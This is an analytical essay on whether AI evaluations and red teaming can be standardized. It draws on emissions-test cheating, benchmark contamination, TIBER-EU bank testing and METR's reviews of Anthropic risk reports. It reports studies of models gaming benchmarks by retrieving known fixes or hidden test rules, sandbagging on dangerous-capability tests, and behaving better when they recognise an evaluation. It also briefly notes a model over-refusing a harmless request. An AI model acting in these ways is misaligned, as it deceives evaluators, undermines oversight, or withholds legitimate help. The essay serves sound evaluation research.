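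According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the Volkswagen group sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an emissions test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software's inputs, such as steering position and speed, closely matched the federal test procedure.

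The earliest of these cars were from the 2009 model year, but the authorities didn't issue the notice until September 2015. Repeating the standard test would not have exposed the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits independent work in 2014 by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, which raised questions about the cars' on-road emissions.

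Europe began to phase in a replacement for its driving cycle in 2017. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) find that the new test is substantially more realistic, but that the gap between official and real-world CO2 values has started to grow again. Excluding plug-in hybrids, data from on-board fuel meters show a gap of 18% for cars first registered in 2021 and 19% for those from 2023. Drivers' own records show only 11–12% for the same years, so the size of the gap is less certain than its growth.

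For plug-in hybrids, the gap rose from 265% to 401% in two years, mainly because the new test assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. Carmakers could benefit from this without manipulating anything, because selling more plug-in hybrids lowered their official average. The EU can detect the problem because, according to the European Environment Agency, new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021 and the Commission must use the data to check whether official values remain representative.

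### Public benchmarks

A high benchmark score brings a developer sales, and would be more valuable if it also helped the developer comply with a law. Distorting the score takes almost no effort, because the benchmark's questions and answers are usually online and can enter the training data by accident, which is called contamination.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the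 programming problems in HumanEval along with their reference solutions, in one case including a typo, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average score over the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
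| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moved ERNIE from first place to last. It may be too harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, or too lenient, since it counts only exact copies. Either way, the models were trained on test questions, but the experiment can't show whether anyone included them in the training data on purpose.

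Agent benchmarks have a similar problem. Terminal-Bench grades a model's work with tests that the model can't see while working. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 stated rules from those hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. Kimi K3.1 even kept following a rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it. *Benchleaking* repeated the check, and an automatic judge found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks for the newer model and 1 of 63 for the older one.

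The team also compared scores on 89 coding tasks and modified versions of them. Two models scored 13 and 16 percentage points lower on the modified versions. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks were harder, so this result is weaker evidence than the copied questions.

OpenAI's experience with coding benchmarks shows how quickly a recommendation can go out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original bug fix or details of the wording for some tasks.

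Scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation to use the benchmark. A committee that had followed that recommendation in February would have written into its standard a benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending less than ten months later.

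Models can also look up the answers during the test. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI agent to review attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful solutions by Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix. The research comes from Cursor, which sells its own coding product. Scores fell sharply when the testers blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access. *Glasseek* (2026) likewise found that several agents built for web research became noticeably less accurate when testers blocked leaked answers. This kind of cheating is easier to stop than contamination, because a tester can change the set-up but can't remove what a model learned in training.

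### Fixed sets of harmful requests

A fixed set of harmful requests has much the same weakness. Suppose a tester writes 328 new requests, the number Anthropic used for Claude 2, and the model refuses them all. The tester can be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than about 1% of similar requests. If the developer had trained the model to refuse those 328 requests, the result would not support that conclusion.

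The developer can gain a reputation for safety with very little effort, because teaching a model to refuse known requests is easier than teaching it to solve hard problems. A tester can check for this by rewording the requests or writing new ones. If the model refuses every original but complies with 10% of the new versions, the original score was misleading. The contamination studies above covered only questions and coding tasks, but it is fairly safe to infer that harmful-request sets face the same risk.

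Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, highlights this finding.

### Capability thresholds and sandbagging

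If a dangerous ability triggers extra precautions, the developer gains from a low score on tests for it. The European Commission's Code of Practice has signatories define their own risk levels and describe the precautions each level requires. A developer that wanted to stay below a level could give the model little time, poor tools or weak instructions during testing, which would also save money. This would be hard to detect from the score, because a capable model in a poor set-up can score the same as a weak model in a good one.

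In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described techniques such as additional tools and repeated attempts. The comparison lists nothing for the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). They may have done this work without publishing it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a low score from one of them reflected the model or the test set-up.

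The model itself might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Some researchers extend the term to developers who understate a model's ability. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous capabilities. Both models did so while still performing well on harmless questions. This shows that models can underperform selectively, but these models were following instructions.

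*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which a red team created models that underperformed unless the user supplied a password, and a blue team tried to identify them. Each of these models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task with the password, which proved that it had the ability. The red team could also create harmless models designed to attract false accusations, so the blue team couldn't win by calling every weak model a sandbagger.

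An evaluator outside the game who suspects a model of sandbagging has no password to confirm it. But the game can't measure how likely a model is to sandbag on its own, because the red team built the underperformance into the models.

### Tests of a model's tendencies

A tendency test measures how a model is likely to behave, such as whether it lies under pressure. The developer gains from a good result and may not have to do anything to distort it. If training happens to produce a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, the result will be too favourable.

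Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs that the models recognize evaluations. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluation, and used them to find an internal signal that separated the two. They then tested the signal on benchmark questions and real users' messages. Given one of each, the signal at its best point in each model distinguished them more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

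The models rarely mentioned being tested. The researchers collected 3,000 responses per model to questions from an honesty benchmark, and an AI judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The strength of the internal signal for a particular prompt hardly helped to predict whether the model would mention a test. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention it. However, the signal may partly reflect differences in topic and style between benchmark questions and users' messages.

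*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, provides more direct evidence that models can behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. The researchers reran an experiment on several models with a note before each prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. Real tests don't usually include such a note, so the effect may be smaller when a model has to work out that it is being tested.

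Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters in practice. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that the term covers several separate things and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one was measured. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

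### Why awareness affects the two kinds of test differently

Recognising a capability test can lead a model to hide what it can do, if it has some reason to underperform, but can't give it abilities it lacks. If a model breaks into a practice network without having seen the answer, it can break into that network, whatever it believed about the situation. Evaluators can respond to underperformance with better elicitation, and a single success is enough to show that a model has an ability it earlier seemed to lack.

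A tendency test has no such safeguard, because a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one that recognises the test can give the same answers. Suppose 10% of models would misbehave in real use. Well-behaved models always pass the test, while misbehaving ones fail it 80% of the time if they don't recognise it. After a pass, the chance that the model is a misbehaving one falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

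Now suppose that misbehaving models recognise the test nine times out of ten and always pass when they do. Their overall chance of passing rises from 20% to 92%. The same calculation then gives about 9%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from the pass.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, just as more laboratory runs wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The closest equivalent of a road test is to examine how a model behaves in real use. This is harder than measuring exhaust gases, partly because of users' privacy and partly because serious misbehaviour may be rare.

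### Private test sets

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on them. Eriksson and colleagues describe an early example of the problem from 2023, when Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy programming problems added to a competition website before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. The older problems were probably in its training data.

A private test set can still leak, for example when a tester sends the questions to a model running on the developer's computers. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by examining the tasks and their tests, which outsiders couldn't do with a fully private set.

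A developer can still pick its luckiest result even when the test questions are secret. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. The Arena let some companies do this and publish only the best score.

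Companies also learned from the votes and prompts. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and based much of the analysis on public data. A private test could prevent both problems by limiting the number of attempts and giving developers only their overall score.

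### Human uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures what people achieve with and without a model's help, so memorised answers matter less than in a benchmark. Participants also ask their own questions over hours or weeks, which probably makes the test harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use.

The developer usually gains from finding no effect, and a small trial costs less and is less likely to detect one. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 40% with it. A trial with 20 people in each group has about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, while one with 100 in each has about an 88% chance. A rule that required only "no significant uplift" would therefore favor the smaller trial, even though the model doubles the success rate.

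Outsiders can detect this if the developer publishes the sample size and the confidence interval. Other choices, such as how much training participants get or when the trial stops, are harder to judge. A regulator could require the developer to register these choices in advance and to show that the effect is unlikely to exceed a stated size. The risk of distortion is inferred from how trials work, but no experiment described here tested it.

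### Process requirements

A process requirement obliges a firm to do something, such as write a test plan or publish its methods, but doesn't set a score, so there are no answers to leak and no result for a model to lower. A firm that wants to save effort can still produce good documents about poor tests, as vendors did when they wrote design documents only to satisfy the Orange Book's evaluators. An inspector can easily see whether a document exists, but needs expertise and access to the model to judge the work behind it.

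Disclosure rules can still add information that firms don't otherwise provide. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 study that found only 9 of 30 models came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Requiring such reports would have given buyers more information, even if some firms had checked carelessly.

### A ranking

The ranking below lists evaluations by how quickly they would probably lose their meaning, fastest first. It assumes that a rule rewards the result and that the developer runs the test, except for private sets, which an outside tester would run.

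| Rank | Evaluation | Cost of distorting it | Chance of detection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public benchmark | Almost none | Moderate | Direct: copied questions, lower scores on modified tasks |
| 2 | Fixed set of harmful requests | Very low | Good, with new requests | Inferred from public benchmarks |
| 3 | Capability threshold that rewards a low score | Negative; weak testing saves money | Low without outside testers | Direct that models can underperform; inferred that firms would exploit it |
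| 4 | Tendency test | None, if the model recognises the test | Low | Direct for recognition and for the effect of an explicit note; inferred for ordinary tests |
| 5 | Private test set | Moderate | Moderate | Direct for selecting the best result; inferred for leaks |
| 6 | Human uplift trial | Moderate | Good, if the design is public | Inferred |
| 7 | Process requirement | Low | Good for missing work, low for poor work | Direct from security certification; inferred for AI |

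The first-place ranking is the most certain, because researchers have found models reproducing the test itself. Harmful-request sets rank second mainly because they share this weakness, and they would stay meaningful longer if testers replaced the requests before each use.

Third and fourth place could easily be swapped. Capability thresholds rank higher because a developer can run a weak test immediately, whereas a tendency test fails only once models recognise it and behave differently. But independent testers with good access could make a threshold much more reliable, perhaps more reliable than a private benchmark. Nobody has an equally good remedy for tendency tests, and they may get worse as models become better at recognising them.

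Process requirements lose their meaning most slowly because they don't depend on a particular set of tasks. They also measure the least, and a firm could satisfy one the day it takes effect without learning anything about its model.

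## Whether red teaming can be standardized

A red team looks for failures that the defender didn't expect, but both sides can read any attack described in a standard. If a standard listed five ways to talk a shop's chatbot into giving out customers' addresses, the shop would probably block those five, and a sixth might still work. Written rules can still cover most of the work of choosing a team, giving it access and writing up what it found, without revealing the attack.

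### AI red teaming without common rules

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early red-teaming exercises. Five tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises used three kinds of team, and their findings depended heavily on who was on the team and how much time they had.

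| Team | Time or other limit | Access to the model | Where the team tended to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers and event visitors | About 30–50 minutes per task | Through an interface only | Harms that were quick to provoke |
| Handpicked experts | Few limits; some exercises lasted 6–7 months | Usually an interface, sometimes a version without safeguards | Chosen risks, in more detail |
| Other language models | Number of prompts and computing power | Usually full access | Offensive replies of the kinds in existing datasets |

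The time a red team has affects which flaws it can find, as well as how many. Suppose a tester has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw in each hour of work. A visitor with 40 minutes has about a 1.3% chance of finding it, and there is a 74% chance that at least one of a hundred such visitors will. But if the attack takes ten hours to build, 40-minute visitors won't find the flaw, however many there are, unless they share their work. In one of the exercises, crowd workers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

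All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led the developer to withhold the model. The flaws may have been fixable, but Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team has a conflict of interest and an external team usually has no power to stop a release. Specific examples of the findings were published for only three exercises, and the full cost was published for none. The six cases came from public reports, so they may not be typical of what companies did in private.

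Researchers were no more consistent. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 papers and found that in some, the attacker could only type prompts, while in others, the attacker could tamper with the training data. A model could look safe in the first kind of study and unsafe in the second.

More recent work has paid more attention to the product around the model. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes attacks on whole systems and acknowledges that many questions about how to run such exercises remain open. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most AI red teaming still focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. A shop's website may let one customer read another's orders even if its model refuses every harmful request, and a team that can test only the model won't find this flaw. Both papers rely mainly on experience and argument. They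 help explain why red teaming results vary, but a controlled trial in which several teams test the same system would be better evidence of how much they vary.

### How financial supervisors test banks

Financial supervisors already have standard procedures for a similar problem. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a European framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). In both schemes, specialists study who might attack a particular bank, and testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems.

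Authorities adopt TIBER-EU voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made this kind of test compulsory for many large financial firms. Significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, as A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), mirror TIBER-EU:

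1. The bank sets up a small control team to manage the test. The staff who defend its systems, known as the blue team, don't know about it, because they would otherwise be more alert than usual. The bank has six months to submit the scope for the authority's approval.
2. An outside intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks studying likely attackers and the bank's weak points. It proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three.
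3. The testers write a plan with specific targets. Once the control team and the authority approve it, they attack for at least 12 weeks and report their progress every week.
4. The testers deliver a report within four weeks of finishing, and the blue team delivers its own within ten. The two sides also replay the attack together.
5. The bank submits a summary and a plan for fixing what the testers found. The authority then issues an attestation.

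The rules also set minimum qualifications. An external team's manager needs five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers need two years each. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire people who don't meet these requirements if it manages the extra risk.

The rules do not prescribe how testers attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook" and that testers should find another route when something blocks them. If they run out of time at one stage, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the next stage. The testers record any help they receive. One scenario may also be a "scenario-X", which involves a threat that nobody has seen yet.

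The LD50 test was a named method, so countries could only retire it together. Under TIBER-EU, an authority can accept a test from another country because the attestation confirms that the bank followed the procedure. Testers can therefore switch to newer attacks without a new agreement between countries.

A bank can't pass or fail a TIBER-EU test. In an older paper cited by Feffer and colleagues, Wood and Duggan argued that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one could make people share less about vulnerabilities. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to use test managers who aren't supervising the same bank at the time. A bank might still prefer an easy test, which is one reason for the authority to approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the tests improve banks'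 defences.

### Routine penetration tests

Many companies buy an ordinary penetration test because a customer or an industry rule requires one. The European Commission considers such tests useful for finding technical weaknesses, but notes that they often cover a single system in isolation. They don't show whether an attacker could trick an employee and then use that employee's account to reach another system, all without being noticed.

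A company that only wants the certificate can make an ordinary test easier by choosing a well-protected system and warning its staff in advance. This is harder in a threat-led test, because an outside specialist studies the likely attacks, the authority approves the scope, and the defenders don't know about the exercise.

Ordinary tests are much cheaper than red team exercises, so a company can run them more often. The ECB cites cost and effort as the reasons TIBER-EU tests are normally three years apart. If a bank takes all the time allowed for preparation and reporting, an exercise with a 12-week attack lasts about 14 months, not counting the authority's reviews. A bank therefore has good reason to run ordinary tests between TIBER-EU tests.

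An AI developer that releases a model every three months couldn't run a 14-month exercise on each one. Even the 12 weeks of active testing are about 60 business days, three times the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example. The developer could instead test the safeguards and monitoring that several models share.

The bank tests' use of threat intelligence and secrecy would also be hard to copy. Intelligence providers can study many real attacks on banks, but they have far less evidence about rare dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The bank rules allow at most one speculative scenario per test, while an AI exercise might need several. Secrecy would work less well because a model may recognise a test even if the developer's staff don't know about it.

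### Which parts of an exercise a standard can fix

The experience of banks and AI developers suggests this division between fixed procedure and open search:

| Part of the exercise | What a standard can fix | What it should leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A duty to state who the attacker is and what they want | The particular attackers and goals |
| Access | A minimum level, and a record of any help | Extra access as the work develops |
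| Team skills | Relevant expertise and independence | The mix of people |
| Time | A minimum | A longer period for harder targets |
| Search for attacks | Legal and safety limits, and record-keeping | The methods and their order |
| Severity rating | A scale with worked examples | Judgement about disputed harms |
| Reporting | Contents and deadlines | How much the public sees |
| Retest | The number of attempts, and a duty to try variants | The variants |

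Reporting is the easiest part of red teaming to standardize. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for the periods before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model the team tested, whether the team had a time limit and who is responsible for fixing the flaws. The same questions remain useful even when the answers change. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to identify significant risks that the team knowingly left untested, so that readers don't take a risk's absence from the report as evidence that the model is safe.

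A standard can require a threat model without specifying which one. Vague instructions let a team choose easy targets, but narrow ones can make it overlook everything else. TIBER-EU offers a reasonable compromise by requiring at least one scenario that affects the availability of a service, one that affects the accuracy of data and one that affects the confidentiality of data. These categories will probably stay relevant longer than any list of current attacks.

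Minimum qualifications for red teamers need more care. Hardly anyone attacked language models for a living before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a rule in 2026 that required five years of such work would exclude almost everyone. It would also exclude chemists and other specialists who understand the harm better than they understand the model. A standard could require the team as a whole to have both kinds of knowledge. To keep testing independent, it could borrow the banking rule that firms using their own testers must bring in outside ones for every third test.

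Severity scales work best where people agree about the harm. Almost everyone objects to a model that leaks private data, but people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with risks that people dispute and 19 only with risks that they agree on. Worked examples would help raters, but the Draize test also had a numerical scale, and laboratories still scored the same substances very differently.

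A standard can specify the statistics for a retest. The same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because a language model's answers vary. Suppose an attack worked in 6 of 20 attempts before the developer's repair and in none of 20 afterwards. The repair has probably helped, but at 95% confidence, the attack could still succeed up to about 14% of the time. The tester would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to lower that limit to 1%. The tester should also try variants, since the developer may have blocked only the original wording.

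### The draft ISO specification on red teaming

ISO and IEC are writing guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system, in the planned technical specification ISO/IEC 42119-7. According to ISO/IEC, it will cover:

- definitions and terms;
- how to identify risks, objectives and "attack vectors", the routes an attacker might take;
- methods for planning and running an exercise;
- procedures for recording and reporting findings;
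- advice on when to use red teaming during a system's life.

The project was still at an early stage in August 2026. According to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the group responsible combines experts from the ISO/IEC committees on AI and on software engineering.

The methods in the red teaming standard will follow the processes in ISO/IEC 29119, the main international series on software testing, "as appropriate". Part 2 of the AI series (ISO/IEC, 2025) also draws on ISO/IEC 29119 and bases the choice of tests on an AI system's risks. Following these processes should help red teams plan and keep records. It should help less with the search for harmful answers, because a conventional software test usually states the input and the correct result in advance. A red team often can't do that, and may only realise that an answer is harmful after seeing it. The words "as appropriate" seem to allow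 for this difference.

According to its scope, part 7 will provide guidance and recommendations, which suits an activity that depends on improvisation. The section on attack vectors poses the greatest risk of ossification, since every team could end up working through the same list of today's attack routes. The specification could also become more binding indirectly, because ISO/IEC says that part 8, on text-generating systems, will contain requirements and build on part 7.

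OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a software security organisation, fixes the order of work in a similar way. It has eight phases:

1. planning
2. reconnaissance
3. mapping the places an attacker could reach
4. exploitation
5. persistence, or keeping the access gained
6. assessing the impact
7. reporting
8. remediation

The manual calls for reproducible findings, which is realistic even though nobody can reproduce the search for attacks. A second team may never come up with the same attack, but it should be able to repeat it from the first team's notes.

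### Automated attacks and comparable scores

Open red teaming is poor at comparing models. If one team finds seven flaws in one model and another finds three in a second model, the first team may have been better at finding flaws. An automated suite avoids this problem by running the same attacks on both models. Suppose 120 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the first model and 40 against the second. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the second model clearly resists that set of attacks better.

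The objection is that developers can train against the suite, as they can with any fixed set of harmful requests. After one of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the organisers released all 38,961 attacks to help others test their models, but any developer could also train on them.

Such training isn't necessarily dishonest, and it protects users from known attacks. But it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which a model declined to explain how to buy a can of Coke. A suite should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

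A standard could instead fix a program that generates attacks and its computing budget. In 14 of the 104 papers, researchers used programs that keep changing a prompt until it works. The program adapts to each model, so memorising earlier prompts helps the developer less. But a developer with its own copy could train the model until that program failed, even though a different program might still succeed.

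A bad score on a known suite of attacks is more informative than a good one. A model that fails has a real weakness, but a model that passes may only have been trained to resist those particular attacks. Developers can therefore use suites as a minimum check before release and to confirm that old flaws haven't returned, as long as suites don't replace the open-ended search for new flaws.

Two independent teams can also produce a rough figure from open search. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model, the other finds 15, and 5 of these are the same. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws, so it may have found about a third of all the flaws, which would make the total

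20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 flaws, which suggests that about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The method also doubles the cost and needs a rule for deciding when two attacks exploit the same flaw. A standard could set that rule and require the teams to work separately, while letting each choose its own attacks.

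## The case for codified evaluations over developer-chosen ones

Where no common test exists, an AI developer usually decides what to test, runs the test on its own model and chooses which results to publish. The main argument for codifying evaluations early is that even an imperfect common test takes some of those decisions away from the developer. It is fairer to compare an outdated standard with the tests that developers actually run than with the best test that researchers could design, which is the comparison critics of codification often make.

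### How developers test and report on their own models

Readers often can't compare the scores that companies report on the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 coding tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and later models on all 500, while OpenAI tested o3-mini and later models on 477. Anthropic averaged Opus 4.6's results over 25 runs but Opus 4.7's over five. The two companies also gave their models different tools.

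Suppose a model solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 83.9%. On the full 500 it would score between 80% and 84.6%, depending on how it did on the other 23. Two leading models could easily change order within that range. Requiring everyone to run all 500 tasks would remove this uncertainty with little extra work, though it would not remove the differences in tools.

Some developers leave out the tests that matter most. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that Meta tested whether Llama 3 complied with harmful requests but didn't account for people removing its safeguards through cheap fine-tuning. Most developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had also published nothing about elicitation.

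Other developer-chosen evaluations rely on weak evidence. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, in which it estimates the risk of a catastrophe from its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on models automating research. Anthropic had rated this risk very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

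The miscount probably mattered less than the sample size. Anthropic surveyed 16 people for the same model's system card. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a view, up to 17% of all employees could still hold it, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, that limit rises only to 18%.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but readers couldn't have established that from its report. A standard could require developers to publish a survey's questions, sample size and missing answers.

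Developers can also change what they promise to do about the results. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and listed safety measures that had cost the company money. Flexibility helps when a commitment depends on a test that has stopped working, but it also lets a developer drop a commitment that has become inconvenient.

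Voluntary reports can reveal things that a fixed test would miss. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures, such as unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A rule requiring only benchmark scores would not have revealed any of this, and nobody outside the company could have found the classifier gap from its published scores.

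Outside testers often have little time and depend on the developer for information. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, half the period that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

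### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

METR's October review covered the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

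Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence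 suggested.

A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities doesn't stay valid for long. At the pace of progress METR measured in November, a developer would need to recheck it several times a year.

The review doesn't show that a common test would have done better, because no existing test can rule out misalignment. A standard could instead require developers to check their methods on models that researchers have trained to misbehave, and to report how many of those models they catch. Anthropic already cites its experience with this kind of adversarial training, so at least one company could realistically meet the requirement.

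METR had much more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had updated it since the previous report.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, but readers still have to trust its judgement about what the evidence showed.

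### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have started bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and compared the team's members to bank examiners. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table covers three of the arrangements.

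| Evaluator | Company | Staff and length | Main subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from models and the company's safety practices | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight | Access within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

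Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can see models' raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise says the right to publicly explain the limits of its work is essential.

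OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet that pledge. Researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

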